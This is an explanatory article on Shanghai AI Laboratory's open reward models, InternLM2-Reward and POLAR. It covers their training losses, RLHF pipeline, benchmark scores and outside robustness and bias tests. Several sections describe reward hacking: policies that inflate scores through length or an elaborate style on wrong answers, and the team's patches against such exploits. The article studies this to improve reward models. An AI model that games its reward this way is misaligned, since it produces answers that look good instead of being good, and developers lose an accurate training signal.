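# InternLM's open reward models: InternLM2-Reward and POLAR

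## What is a reward model, and what has the InternLM team released?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train language models, making high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

InternLM2-Reward (2024) and POLAR (2025) are families of reward models whose weights anyone can download. The InternLM team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, built both, working with Fudan University on POLAR. The team also publishes language models, image-and-text models and the software for training, serving and testing them. All of these appear on the laboratory's *Intern Large Models* page on the hosting site Hugging Face.

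InternLM2-Reward was trained on about 2.4 million preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. POLAR was first pre-trained to tell whether two texts came from the same language model, and it scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer that serves as a good example. The main open question about POLAR is whether this pre-training produces a better training signal, or whether the reference answers and the later fine-tuning data account for its results.

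### The training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Researchers call this model the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to any prompt. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts. One complete generated text is a trajectory.
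2. The reward model reads each prompt with its answer and gives the answer a score.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The main experiments on both InternLM families used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO compares each score with the score one would expect from the current policy, raises the probability of answers that beat the expectation and lowers the probability of the rest. It also limits how much the policy gains from a large change in any one update.
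4. The updated policy generates new answers, and the loop starts again.

The reward is only half of what PPO maximises. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, the POLAR paper, write the full objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,\tau) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\tau|x)\,\|\,\pi_{init}(\tau|x)\big) \right]$$

Here r(x, τ) is the score of trajectory τ for prompt x, π is the current policy, and π_init is the policy before training. The KL divergence D_KL measures how much π differs from π_init, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. In practice, trainers usually subtract a penalty from each answer's score, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under π to its probability under π_init.

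*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.05 for its PPO runs. At that value, if training has doubled the probability of an answer, the penalty is 0.05 × 0.69, or only about 0.03 points. But a long answer has hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the ratios multiply. If each of 500 tokens has become 10% more probable, the penalty is about 2.4 points, enough to cancel a large gain in reward. The penalty therefore lets the policy change its answers a little but discourages large changes. This matters because the reward model learned from ordinary answers, and there's little reason to trust its scores on text that looks nothing like them.

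### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula

The scores have to come from somewhere, and for most reward models they come from preference pairs. An annotator, or another AI model, sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the standard recipe, developers then copy a language model, swap its final layer for one that outputs a single number, and train the copy to predict the annotators' choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

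$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the reward model predicts a 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, chance that annotators would prefer A. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the gap. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and raw scores from two different reward models are not comparable.

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative to the rejected ones.

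In an example on the model card for the 7B version of InternLM2-Reward, a user asks a chatbot its name. One answer is that it is InternLM2, a helpful assistant, and the other is "I have no idea." InternLM reports a score of 0.77 for the first answer and −2.22 for the second. The formula converts that gap into a 95% preference for the first answer.

Human labels are noisy, however. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on older human preference datasets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagree with one another. A reward model that agrees with every label in such a dataset has probably memorised some of the noise.

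### Reward hacking, and checking by rule

Training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not the developers wanted it. Suppose annotators mostly preferred the longer of two answers because longer ones tended to be more thorough. The reward model may then score answers higher just for being longer, and the trained policy may write six paragraphs on how long to boil an egg when one sentence would be better. Raising the reward score without producing the better answers it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier research that found a strong correlation between an answer's length and its reward.

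The problem can appear even without any training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had reward models pick the best answer out of as many as 32. On a set of coding problems, many of the reward models over-optimised, meaning that beyond some point, extra candidates made their picks worse. A bigger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores well.

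An alternative to a learned reward model is to check answers by rule. A program can compare the final number in a maths solution with the known result, or run code against a set of tests. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with rewards of this kind. These checks are much harder for a policy to exploit, but they only work where someone can write the rule, and Dou and colleagues note that this is rarely practical for writing or translation.

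*Intern-S1* (2025), the laboratory's report on a scientific model that handles text and images, describes a training run that used both methods. For maths and other questions with known answers, the researchers combined a rule-based checker with a small language model that judges correctness, because rules alone reject some correct answers. They scored each of these answers as pass or fail. For open-ended conversation, they used POLAR-7B as the main reward, with reference answers from a randomly chosen leading language model. POLAR is somewhere between an ordinary reward model and a checker, because it needs an example answer for every prompt, but the example doesn't have to be the only right one.

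### How researchers test reward models

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which a reward model scores the better answer higher. Guessing gets 50%.

Lambert and colleagues built the first general benchmark of this kind, RewardBench, with 2,985 prompts in four categories. Chat (358 prompts) pairs clearly good answers with clearly weaker ones. Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and rejected answers that look polished but answer a slightly different prompt. Safety (740) tests whether the reward model prefers refusals when a request is dangerous and real answers when a harmless request contains alarming words. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code and correct maths with faulty maths. The paper's overall score also includes a group of older preference datasets at half weight. InternLM's published totals are the plain mean of the four categories,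 so they aren't directly comparable with the paper's.

By 2025 the best models had little room left to improve on RewardBench, and Malik and colleagues wrote a harder successor, RewardBench 2. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (whether the answer stays on the question) and ties, where several answers are equally right and a good reward model should not strongly prefer one of them. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them in training. Outside the ties domain, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop must come from the format, because a model that wins each comparison 90% of the time would beat three wrong answers only 73%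 of the time if the comparisons were independent.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is meant to be broad, with more than 18,000 pairs across 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. It also has a best-of-N test, in which the reward model must score the winning answer above every losing answer on a list. The labels come from GPT-4, and human annotators agreed with them on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs in a sample, so some apparent errors on RMB are disagreements with GPT-4. Dou and colleagues chose RMB as their main preference test for POLAR, and six of POLAR's authors had also worked on RMB.

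All of these tests are proxies for whether training against the reward model produces a better policy. Frick and colleagues tried to measure this directly in September 2024, using nine reward models with high RewardBench scores, two of them from the InternLM2-Reward family. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then used each reward model's rankings of those answers to build a separate set of preference pairs. They trained one copy of Llama on each set and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, they found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and users' preferences. Of the two InternLM models, the one with the higher RewardBench score produced the less popular policy.

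All nine reward models came from the top of the leaderboard, where small quirks can easily outweigh real differences in quality, so this result doesn't mean that a worse reward model trains a better model. Frick and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of repeatedly generating and scoring new answers as PPO does, and they warn that PPO might behave differently. On their own benchmark, accuracy on real users' votes predicted the outcome best, and a reward model's scores in its weakest categories were more informative than its average score.

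In later work, Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers. The scores were much less predictive when the researchers used PPO to train policies with 17 reward models. Low scores gave some warning of poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as the reward model suited the policy. Results dropped sharply when the two had different starting models, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark.

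A benchmark can thus rule out a bad reward model, but finding out whether a good one works well in training requires training a model with it. POLAR's reinforcement learning results therefore matter more than its accuracy scores. The effect of the starting model is also relevant, because both families were built from InternLM models and many users will want to train a Llama or Qwen model.

### The releases

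The sizes below are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

| | InternLM2-Reward | POLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 19 July 2024 | July 2025 |
| Sizes | 1.8B, 7B, 20B | 1.8B, 7B |
| Base model | InternLM2 chat models after supervised fine-tuning (for the 7B, InternLM2-Chat-7B-SFT) | InternLM2.5-series models |
| Input | Prompt and answer | Prompt, reference answer and answer |
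| Licence | Code: Apache-2.0. Weights: open for research, free commercial use on application | Apache-2.0 for code and weights |
| Fine-tuning | XTuner | XTuner |
| Serving and RL | Python functions for scoring and ranking | LMDeploy, SGLang and vLLM for serving; VERL for RL |

XTuner is the team's own toolkit for fine-tuning models, and LMDeploy is its toolkit for serving them. Since September 2025, InternLM's *POLAR* repository has included a worked example for VERL, a reinforcement learning library.

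The weights of all five models are public. For POLAR, the team also released "Base" checkpoints, which are pre-trained but not fine-tuned. Much of the code is public: XTuner contains the reward-model training techniques from the InternLM2 report, and the POLAR repository has fine-tuning configurations and scripts for scoring answers. However, the InternLM2-Reward model card doesn't link to the preference pairs, and the POLAR repository's documentation doesn't mention a release of the pre-training corpus or code. An outsider could still run a useful test by fine-tuning a POLAR Base checkpoint and an ordinary InternLM2.5 model on the same data, then training policies with both. Repeating the pre-training would require rebuilding the corpus first.

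Neither family seems to have had a direct successor by late 2026. An undated list of the team's Hugging Face collections has only two named for reward models, InternLM2-Reward and POLAR. The models at the top of Shanghai AI Laboratory's main page on Hugging Face are mostly large scientific and agentic systems. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues) presents a reward model for image-and-text systems, but that model predates POLAR and does a different job.

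POLAR is still in use. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), an August paper on training models to write peer reviews and rebuttals, combines a POLAR score with checks on format, tool use and citations. The laboratory's recent training leans towards answers that a program can verify, judging by *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes large-scale reinforcement learning "under verifiable objectives". That may be why the team hasn't released a new general reward model, though it hasn't given a reason.

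## How was InternLM2-Reward trained and used, and how well does it judge answers?

The InternLM team published the recipe for InternLM2-Reward in March 2024, a few months before releasing the weights. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao et al., 2024) describes how they trained the InternLM2-Chat models with RLHF. They were trying to fix two problems: people want conflicting things from an answer, and policies learn to exploit reward models.

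### One reward model, several standards

If someone asks a chatbot how to pick a lock, clear instructions are the most helpful answer, but an annotator labelling for harmlessness might prefer a refusal. A reward model trained on both sets of labels therefore learns from conflicting examples, and a model that does well on one set may not do well on the other. On public test sets, UltraRM-13B, a reward model from outside InternLM, agreed with the labels on 75% of helpfulness pairs but only 37% of harmlessness pairs, which is worse than guessing.

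Meta's Llama 2 team handled the conflict by training separate reward models. Cai and colleagues instead trained a single conditional reward model, which is given a different system prompt (text placed before the conversation) for each domain. The same answer can therefore get different scores under different standards. The reward model starts as a copy of a chat model that has already learned to follow many kinds of instructions, and the method makes use of that ability.

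The 2.4 million preference pairs cover dialogue, articles, poetry, summaries, code, maths and formatted output. The researchers took the score from a special token at the end of each text. They trained for only one pass through the data to limit overfitting.

To test the system prompts, the InternLM team trained a 7B reward model on mixed data with and without them. The table gives each version's accuracy in percent.

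| Test set | Without prompts | With prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (Anthropic, base) | 73.26 | 75.10 | 1.84 |
| Helpfulness (Anthropic, online) | 64.45 | 66.98 | 2.53 |
| Harmlessness (Anthropic) | 72.48 | 73.19 | 0.71 |
| Summaries (OpenAI) | 68.25 | 75.37 | 7.12 |
| Reddit replies (Stanford SHP) | 69.24 | 75.76 | 6.52 |
| Maths steps (PRM800K) | 72.11 | 77.18 | 5.07 |

The prompts helped on every test set, but they helped least on helpfulness and harmlessness, the usual example of conflicting preferences. The prompts may mostly indicate which kind of label the reward model should predict, such as the popularity of a Reddit reply or the correctness of a line of algebra. These labels have little in common, so distinguishing them is useful when one model has to cover many domains. But the results are weaker evidence that the prompts resolve conflicts between values.

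### Discounting easy pairs and limiting the scores

Many of the pairs in a dataset this large are easy, and under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss they keep influencing training long after the reward model gets them right. Cai and colleagues used a modified version, the focal ranking loss:

$$L_{ranking} = -\left(1 - 2\max\left(0,\; P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^{\gamma} \log P$$

P is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labelled preference, and the researchers set γ to 2. Without the bracket, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The bracket equals 1 whenever the reward model is wrong (P below 0.5) and shrinks towards 0 as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. At P = 0.9, for example, the bracket is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, and squaring it gives 0.04.

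| P | Bradley-Terry loss | Multiplier | Focal ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (right, confident) | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 (right, unsure) | 0.511 | 0.64 | 0.327 |
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.916 | 1 | 0.916 |

With the ordinary loss, a hundred pairs at P = 0.9 add up to 10.5, far more than the 0.9 from a single misjudged pair. The focal loss reduces their total to 0.4. However, some pairs are hard because the annotator picked the wrong answer, and those still count in full. Training on the data only once probably limits the damage.

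A second term keeps each score x between −5 and 5:

$$L_{penalty} = -\big(\log(x+5) + \log(5-x)\big)$$

The total loss is the ranking loss plus 0.02 times this penalty. The penalty is lowest at x = 0 and almost flat over most of the range, so moving a score from 0 to 4 adds only 0.02 to the total loss. It rises without limit as the score approaches 5 or −5.

The ranking loss can't keep scores within a fixed range, because it depends only on the gap between two scores. The size of the scores matters in PPO, which weighs them against the KL penalty. The team's training method required several new reward models, and the fixed range allowed the team to swap them in without retuning PPO.

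### Three rounds of training and patching

Cai and colleagues call their method online RLHF because they kept updating the reward model as the policy changed. They ran three rounds, with two kinds of update.

The fast path patches specific exploits. After each round of PPO, the researchers looked for reward hacking. When they found an exploit, they compared answers from early and late in the round and built preference pairs that showed it. They report that adding 20 to 100 such pairs to the training data largely stopped the reward model from rewarding that exploit, which is surprisingly few compared with the 2.4 million. They don't give examples of the exploits or say how common each was before and after the patch.

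The slow path improves the reward model more generally. Professional annotators compared answers from the original chat model and from early and late PPO checkpoints. Answers from late checkpoints matter because they score highly and ordinary training data contains few like them. Labelling takes time, so each round began with whatever labels were ready, even if none covered the newest policy's answers.

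The PPO runs used four models of equal size:

- the policy
- a frozen copy of the starting policy, for measuring the KL divergence
- the frozen reward model
- a critic, which estimates the score to expect from the current policy

Only the reward model received the domain's system prompt. Training covered about 200,000 prompts in about 400 iterations, and the team released the checkpoints that performed best on validation data.

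The researchers started the critic as a copy of the reward model without its final layer and trained it for 50 iterations before they began updating the policy. Compared with a critic copied from the chat model, it made larger errors in the first few iterations but consistently smaller ones after about 20, and the policy received higher rewards.

The KL coefficient was 0.01, a fifth of the value that Malik and colleagues used for RewardBench 2. This left the policy fairly free to move away from its starting point, which makes reward hacking easier and probably made the patches more important. The researchers also mixed in pre-training text to keep the policy from forgetting what it had already learned.

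### InternLM2-Chat before and after RLHF

The team released its chat models from before and after RLHF, and Cai and colleagues compared them on five alignment benchmarks. AlpacaEval and CompassArena are scored by win rate, MT-Bench and AlignBench on a ten-point scale, and IFEval by accuracy.

| Benchmark | Judge | 7B before | 7B after | 20B before | 20B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (English) | GPT-4 Turbo | 6.9 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 21.8 |
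| MT-Bench (English) | AI judge | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| CompassArena (Chinese) | GPT-4 Turbo | 14.1 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 31.4 |
| AlignBench (Chinese) | CritiqueLLM | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | Rules | 48.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 42.2 |

The gains on AlpacaEval and CompassArena are large, but every improvement in the table is on a benchmark scored by an AI judge. Both models got worse on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions about things like letter case and keywords. The reward model may have put too little weight on exact instructions. Some of the gains may also reflect a style that AI judges rate highly, since the preference data included AI-made pairs.

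On other benchmarks, the 20B model still scored 66.5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but improved from 46.4 to 55.4 on CIBench, a test of data analysis with code.

These results don't isolate the reward model's effect. They compare a model without RLHF to one that went through a full pipeline of PPO, 200,000 prompts, new human labels and three rounds of patches. A different reward model in the same pipeline might have done as well or better. The experiment with system prompts doesn't isolate the effect either, because it measured accuracy on preference pairs, not the quality of a trained policy.

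### Are the released weights the same?

It's unclear whether the public reward models are the ones used to train InternLM2-Chat. InternLM's model cards for the 7B and 20B versions both say that the model "was applied to the RLHF training process of InternLM2-Chat". XTuner's *Reward Model 介绍*, a Chinese-language introduction to reward models, says the team trained the technical report's reward model with XTuner, but the report names a different framework, InternEvo, for pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

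The three rounds of patching must have produced several versions of each reward model, and the model cards don't specify which one the team released. InternLM (2024) uploaded the 20B weights on 28 June, three months after the report, so the team may also have retrained the models in that time with the same recipe. If so, the chat results are evidence for the method but only indirect evidence about the models that people can download.

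### RewardBench scores

InternLM published these results with the release:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 80.6 | 95.0 | 58.1 | 81.8 | 87.4 |
| 7B | 86.6 | 98.6 | 66.7 | 88.3 | 92.8 |
| 20B | 89.5 | 98.6 | 74.1 | 89.4 | 95.7 |

Models of every size score lowest on Chat Hard, the category with polished answers to a slightly different question. Size also helps most in this category. The smallest model scores only 8 points above guessing, and the largest scores 24 above.

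InternLM left out the conditional system prompts "for a fair comparison", so these scores don't test the method's main idea. The sample code on the model card doesn't include the prompts either. Outside testers have probably left them out too, so most published scores may understate how well the models perform with the right prompt.

The 20B model ranked near the top of RewardBench in July 2024, but its exact rank at release is unclear. It wasn't first, because NVIDIA had already presented a far larger reward model in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) lists that model at 92.0. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that InternLM's 20B model was still among the ten best reward models that output a score directly as of 2 December 2024.

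The InternLM model later fell in the rankings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ArmoRM, an 8B model with a score of about 90.5, in 24th place as of September 2025. The InternLM model probably ranked lower.

### Stereotypes and irrelevant answers

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), the most recent outside test, examines social bias in 27 models and studies five closely, including InternLM2-7B-Reward. Of those five, InternLM2-7B-Reward had the highest accuracy on ETHICS, a set of moral judgements (75.1%), and the lowest on Moral Stories, which pairs actions that follow a social norm with actions that break it (88.0%). The ETHICS result doesn't mean much, because the model's clearest lead was on common-sense morality questions, where Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that scores depended heavily on how they built the pairs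 and worded the prompt.

StereoSet tests for stereotyping by giving a short context and three possible continuations: one fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored the contradicting continuation above the stereotyped one in about 59% of pairs, the strongest such preference among the five models. But it also scored the irrelevant continuation above the stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. The stereotyped continuation makes sense in context, and the other four models favoured it over the irrelevant one 87% to 95% of the time. InternLM's 20B model also failed to favour the continuation that made sense.

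A developer using such a model to pick the best of several answers might get irrelevant ones. But the result depends on the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, the 7B model chose the irrelevant sentence in only about 13% of pairs, and its preference for contradicting stereotypes reversed slightly. InternLM's training may partly explain this, because a reward model that learned to judge by the system prompt could behave erratically without a clear instruction. Testing the model with the original system prompts would help settle this.

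### Typos, links and translation

Small changes to the input can also affect a reward model's judgment. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how confident 26 reward models were in the right answer in chat pairs from an existing benchmark. They then made ten kinds of change that shouldn't affect which answer is better. Five altered the prompt, for instance with typos or an irrelevant web link, and five altered the answers, for instance with synonyms or a translation. Their effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops.

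InternLM2-Reward was fragile. Seven of the ten changes caused a statistically significant drop in the 7B model's confidence, and only one of the 26 models was affected by more. The effect size was 0.41 for adding an irrelevant link after the prompt and 0.39 for typos. Six changes affected the 20B model, with translation having the largest effect (0.52). Only four affected the 1.8B model, so the larger models were not more robust, though a less accurate model may also have less confidence to lose. Making the answers longer had no significant effect at any size.

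Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten reward models, both in clean conditions and with these changes added. The more fragile the reward model, the worse the policy trained with the changes did against its clean counterpart (a rank correlation of −0.88). The sample is small, but the result suggests that the fragility carries over into training.

### Role play

InternLM2-Reward did better at judging role play. For *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of replies from chatbots playing a character. Three annotators compared the replies on criteria such as storytelling, staying in character and safety.

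The 20B model had the highest average accuracy of the existing open reward models, at 70.6%. A 70B model from the Allen Institute for AI got 70.4%, and the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B got 70.1%. Judging by the reported percentages, each category had only about 50 to 70 pairs, so these three models are effectively tied. Still, some models that beat InternLM's on RewardBench did far worse here. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.0 on RewardBench but only 58.5% on this test.

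Specialised training mattered much more than the choice of general reward model. Ding and colleagues trained their own 8B model on human rankings of role-play replies, and it reached 88.3%.

### Style against substance, and newer reward models

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model can spot subtle errors when the style of the answers varies. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, and the wrong answer does in hard pairs. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 85.4% on easy pairs to 45.1% on hard ones, where it scored the wrong answer higher more than half the time. The 20B model fell from 82.6% to 50.7%, about the same as guessing. A policy trained against either model could therefore increase its reward by writing wrong answers in a more elaborate style.

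Other reward models of the time shared this weakness. NVIDIA's 340B model scored only 56.1% on the hard pairs. It averaged 69.5% across all difficulty levels, slightly above InternLM's 20B (68.3%) and 7B (67.1%) models.

Newer reward models score much higher. *ReasonGRM* (2025) presents a 32B model that reasons in writing before it judges and scores 86.8% overall and 81.8% on the hard pairs. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, a collection of benchmark results, lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M at 96% on RM-Bench and 86.5% on RewardBench 2. That model is about the same size as InternLM's 7B model and also outputs a score directly, so the improvement doesn't depend on a larger model or written reasoning.

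Outside researchers have mostly run tests like these on InternLM2-Reward, although Frick and colleagues also used two of the models to train policies. An undated snapshot of the 7B InternLM model card shows 649 downloads in the previous month.

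## How does POLAR train a reward model to tell policies apart?

InternLM2-Reward needed 2.4 million labelled pairs and new annotations as the policy changed. Dou and colleagues designed POLAR to rely less on labels. They argue that preference labels are expensive, that annotators apply different standards, and that reward models trained on such labels do poorly on unfamiliar text. In the slides for their conference talk, *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), they add that the labels have to cover every stage of the policy's training.

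The POLAR paper also objects that each label ties the reward model to one criterion. A criterion often has an opposite that would reverse the ranking of answers, and nobody could label data for all of them. Most reversed criteria are useless, since few developers want a reward model that prefers buggy code. The argument is stronger where people ordinarily disagree, such as on whether an answer should be brief or thorough.

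Language models learn many tasks from one objective, predicting the next token. Dou and colleagues wanted an equally general objective for reward models, and chose to train them to judge whether the same policy wrote two texts. Nobody has to label the texts by hand, because the researchers know which model generated each one. The criterion for a good answer comes from a reference answer, which shows the reward model what kind of answer the developer wants.

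### From the KL penalty to a policy discriminator

The argument for this objective starts from what PPO maximises, the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. For any reward r, this has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(\tau|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{init}(\tau|x)\,e^{r(x,\tau)/\beta}$$

The best policy π* multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

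$$r(x,\tau) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau|x)}{\pi_{init}(\tau|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The rest gives an answer a high reward if the target policy π* is much more likely to produce it than the starting policy is.

Suppose the starting policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the target policy 80% of the time, and β is 1. A correct answer has a reward of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and a wrong one −1.39. The starting policy's average reward is −0.83 and the target policy's is 0.83, so the average rises as the policy approaches the target.

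Dou and colleagues conclude that a reward model is a policy discriminator, which measures how far the policy in training is from the target policy. If that's right, developers could train one by teaching it to tell policies apart, without first deciding what makes an answer good.

The algebra is correct, but it holds for every possible reward, including one that favors rude answers and so has a rude π*. The formula also can't be used to compute scores directly, because nobody knows the target policy's probabilities. POLAR substitutes a single reference answer for the target policy, and it learns from other pairs of policies instead of the user's own starting policy. The derivation motivates this training method, but these choices, though reasonable, don't follow from the formula.

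The paper is also inconsistent about what the score means. Dou and colleagues describe the average score for two policies' answers as an estimate of the divergence between the policies. But a divergence is zero for identical policies and grows as they differ, while POLAR's training gives higher scores to more similar policies. The score is therefore more like a negative divergence. The loss still trains the scores in the intended direction, so the problem is only in the explanation.

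### One training example

Each pre-training example has a prompt and three texts. Suppose the prompt is the opening of a news article about a bridge closure. Policy A, say Llama-3.1-8B, continues it twice, and policy B, say Qwen2.5-7B, continues it once. One of A's continuations serves as the reference, the other is the positive example and B's is the negative example. The loss is

$$L_{pre\text{-}train} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,\tau_{A1},\tau_{A2}) - r(x,\tau_{A1},\tau_{B1})\big)\right]$$

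where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and τ_A1 is the reference. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that the "winner" is now the text by the reference's author.

The label does not depend on the text's quality. If A is a weak model and B is a strong one, A's text is still the positive example.

The reward model takes as input a single sequence containing the prompt and reference, a separator, the prompt again with the candidate, and a closing marker. As with InternLM2-Reward, the score comes from the closing marker. Because the reference and candidate are in the same sequence, the network can compare their details directly.

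### What the loss rewards

Dou and colleagues don't work out what a perfectly trained model would output, but one can derive it from the loss. Take two candidates, u and v, one from the reference's policy and one from another policy. Let S(u) be the probability of u under the policy that the reference implies, and O(u) its probability under the other policies in the pool. The odds that u is the match are then S(u)O(v) to S(v)O(u). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap equals the logarithm of these odds, so the ideal score is

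$$r^*(x,\tau_{ref},\tau) \approx \log\frac{S(\tau)}{O(\tau)} + c$$

The constant c can depend on the prompt and the reference but not on the candidate. The result is approximate because the two candidates always come from different policies, so the draws aren't quite independent.

This resembles the log ratio in the original derivation, but the policy implied by the reference replaces the target, and the rest of the pool replaces the starting policy. The match is close only if one answer is enough to tell a lot about the policy that wrote it, and if the pool resembles the policy the developer wants to train.

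The formula also shows that pre-training doesn't measure how good an answer is. An answer that every model is equally likely to give has a ratio of 1, so its reward is just the constant, even if the answer is perfect. An answer that the reference's policy gives eight times as often as the others gets an extra log 8, or about 2.1 points. That difference might come from the policy's accuracy or from its tendency to use bullet points.

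Another difference is that the derivation multiplies the log ratio by β, while the loss doesn't. In the earlier example, suppose a reward model has learned the log ratio exactly and a developer runs PPO with β = 0.05. The best policy under that reward would answer correctly almost every time, compared with 80% for the target. That improves correctness, but PPO would exaggerate the target's stylistic habits in the same way. Fine-tuning changes the scale of the scores, so it's hard to say how strong this effect is in practice.

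### The corpus and the computing bill

To build the corpus, the researchers took openings of up to 1,024 tokens from ordinary pre-training documents. For each opening, they picked two policies at random and used them to generate continuations of up to 4,096 tokens. They also added a small number of human instructions, which chat models answered.

| Source of text | Policies | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
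| Base models, trained to continue text | 131 | 3.56 trillion |
| Chat models, trained to follow instructions | 53 | 0.04 trillion |

Some policies got stuck repeating the same text. The team shortened the repeated passages but deliberately left signs of the repetition because it helps identify the policy.

Only about 1% of the tokens came from chat models, although POLAR's main use is to score chat answers. Of the 184 policies, 131 are base models, and 78 of those are checkpoints of InternLM3-8B saved at different points in one training run. Checkpoints from nearby points probably write very similarly, which makes them useful for teaching fine distinctions but adds little variety to the pool.

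The pool included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which are three of the four policies that the team later trained with POLAR. Those experiments therefore don't test how POLAR handles a completely unfamiliar starting policy. The pool didn't include GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, the models that wrote the reference answers for those experiments.

Both POLAR models started from InternLM2.5 models that had already gone through ordinary pre-training. The 7B model was initially trained on 4 trillion tokens, and a second round of pre-training added 3.6 trillion. The second round used 912 NVIDIA H800 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. For the 1.8B model, it used only 0.94 trillion tokens and took about 18,000 GPU-hours (320 GPUs for 57 hours), so any comparison of the two models reflects differences in both size and amount of training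 data.

These figures don't include generating the corpus, which required running models with as many as 72B parameters. Dou and colleagues expect data preparation to take considerably more resources for POLAR than for an ordinary language model.

### Fine-tuning on ranked answers

The second stage uses human preferences. The team collected 150,000 prompts, mostly from public preference datasets, with three answers to each. Company staff ranked the answers from best to worst. The best answer became the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst, using the same loss as in the first stage. This training took about half an hour on at most 16 GPUs.

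InternLM2-Reward used 16 times as many labelled examples as POLAR, but Dou and colleagues overstate how much less labelled data POLAR needs than other reward models. They list 40 million labelled samples for Skywork-Reward-8B, but elsewhere in the appendix they describe its training data as 80,000 preference pairs. The larger figure probably belongs to the later Skywork-Reward-V2. If so, Skywork-Reward-8B needed fewer labelled examples than POLAR. They also list 15.1 million for WorldPM-72B, a reward model from the Qwen team, but those pairs came from public forums, so they didn't require paid annotators.

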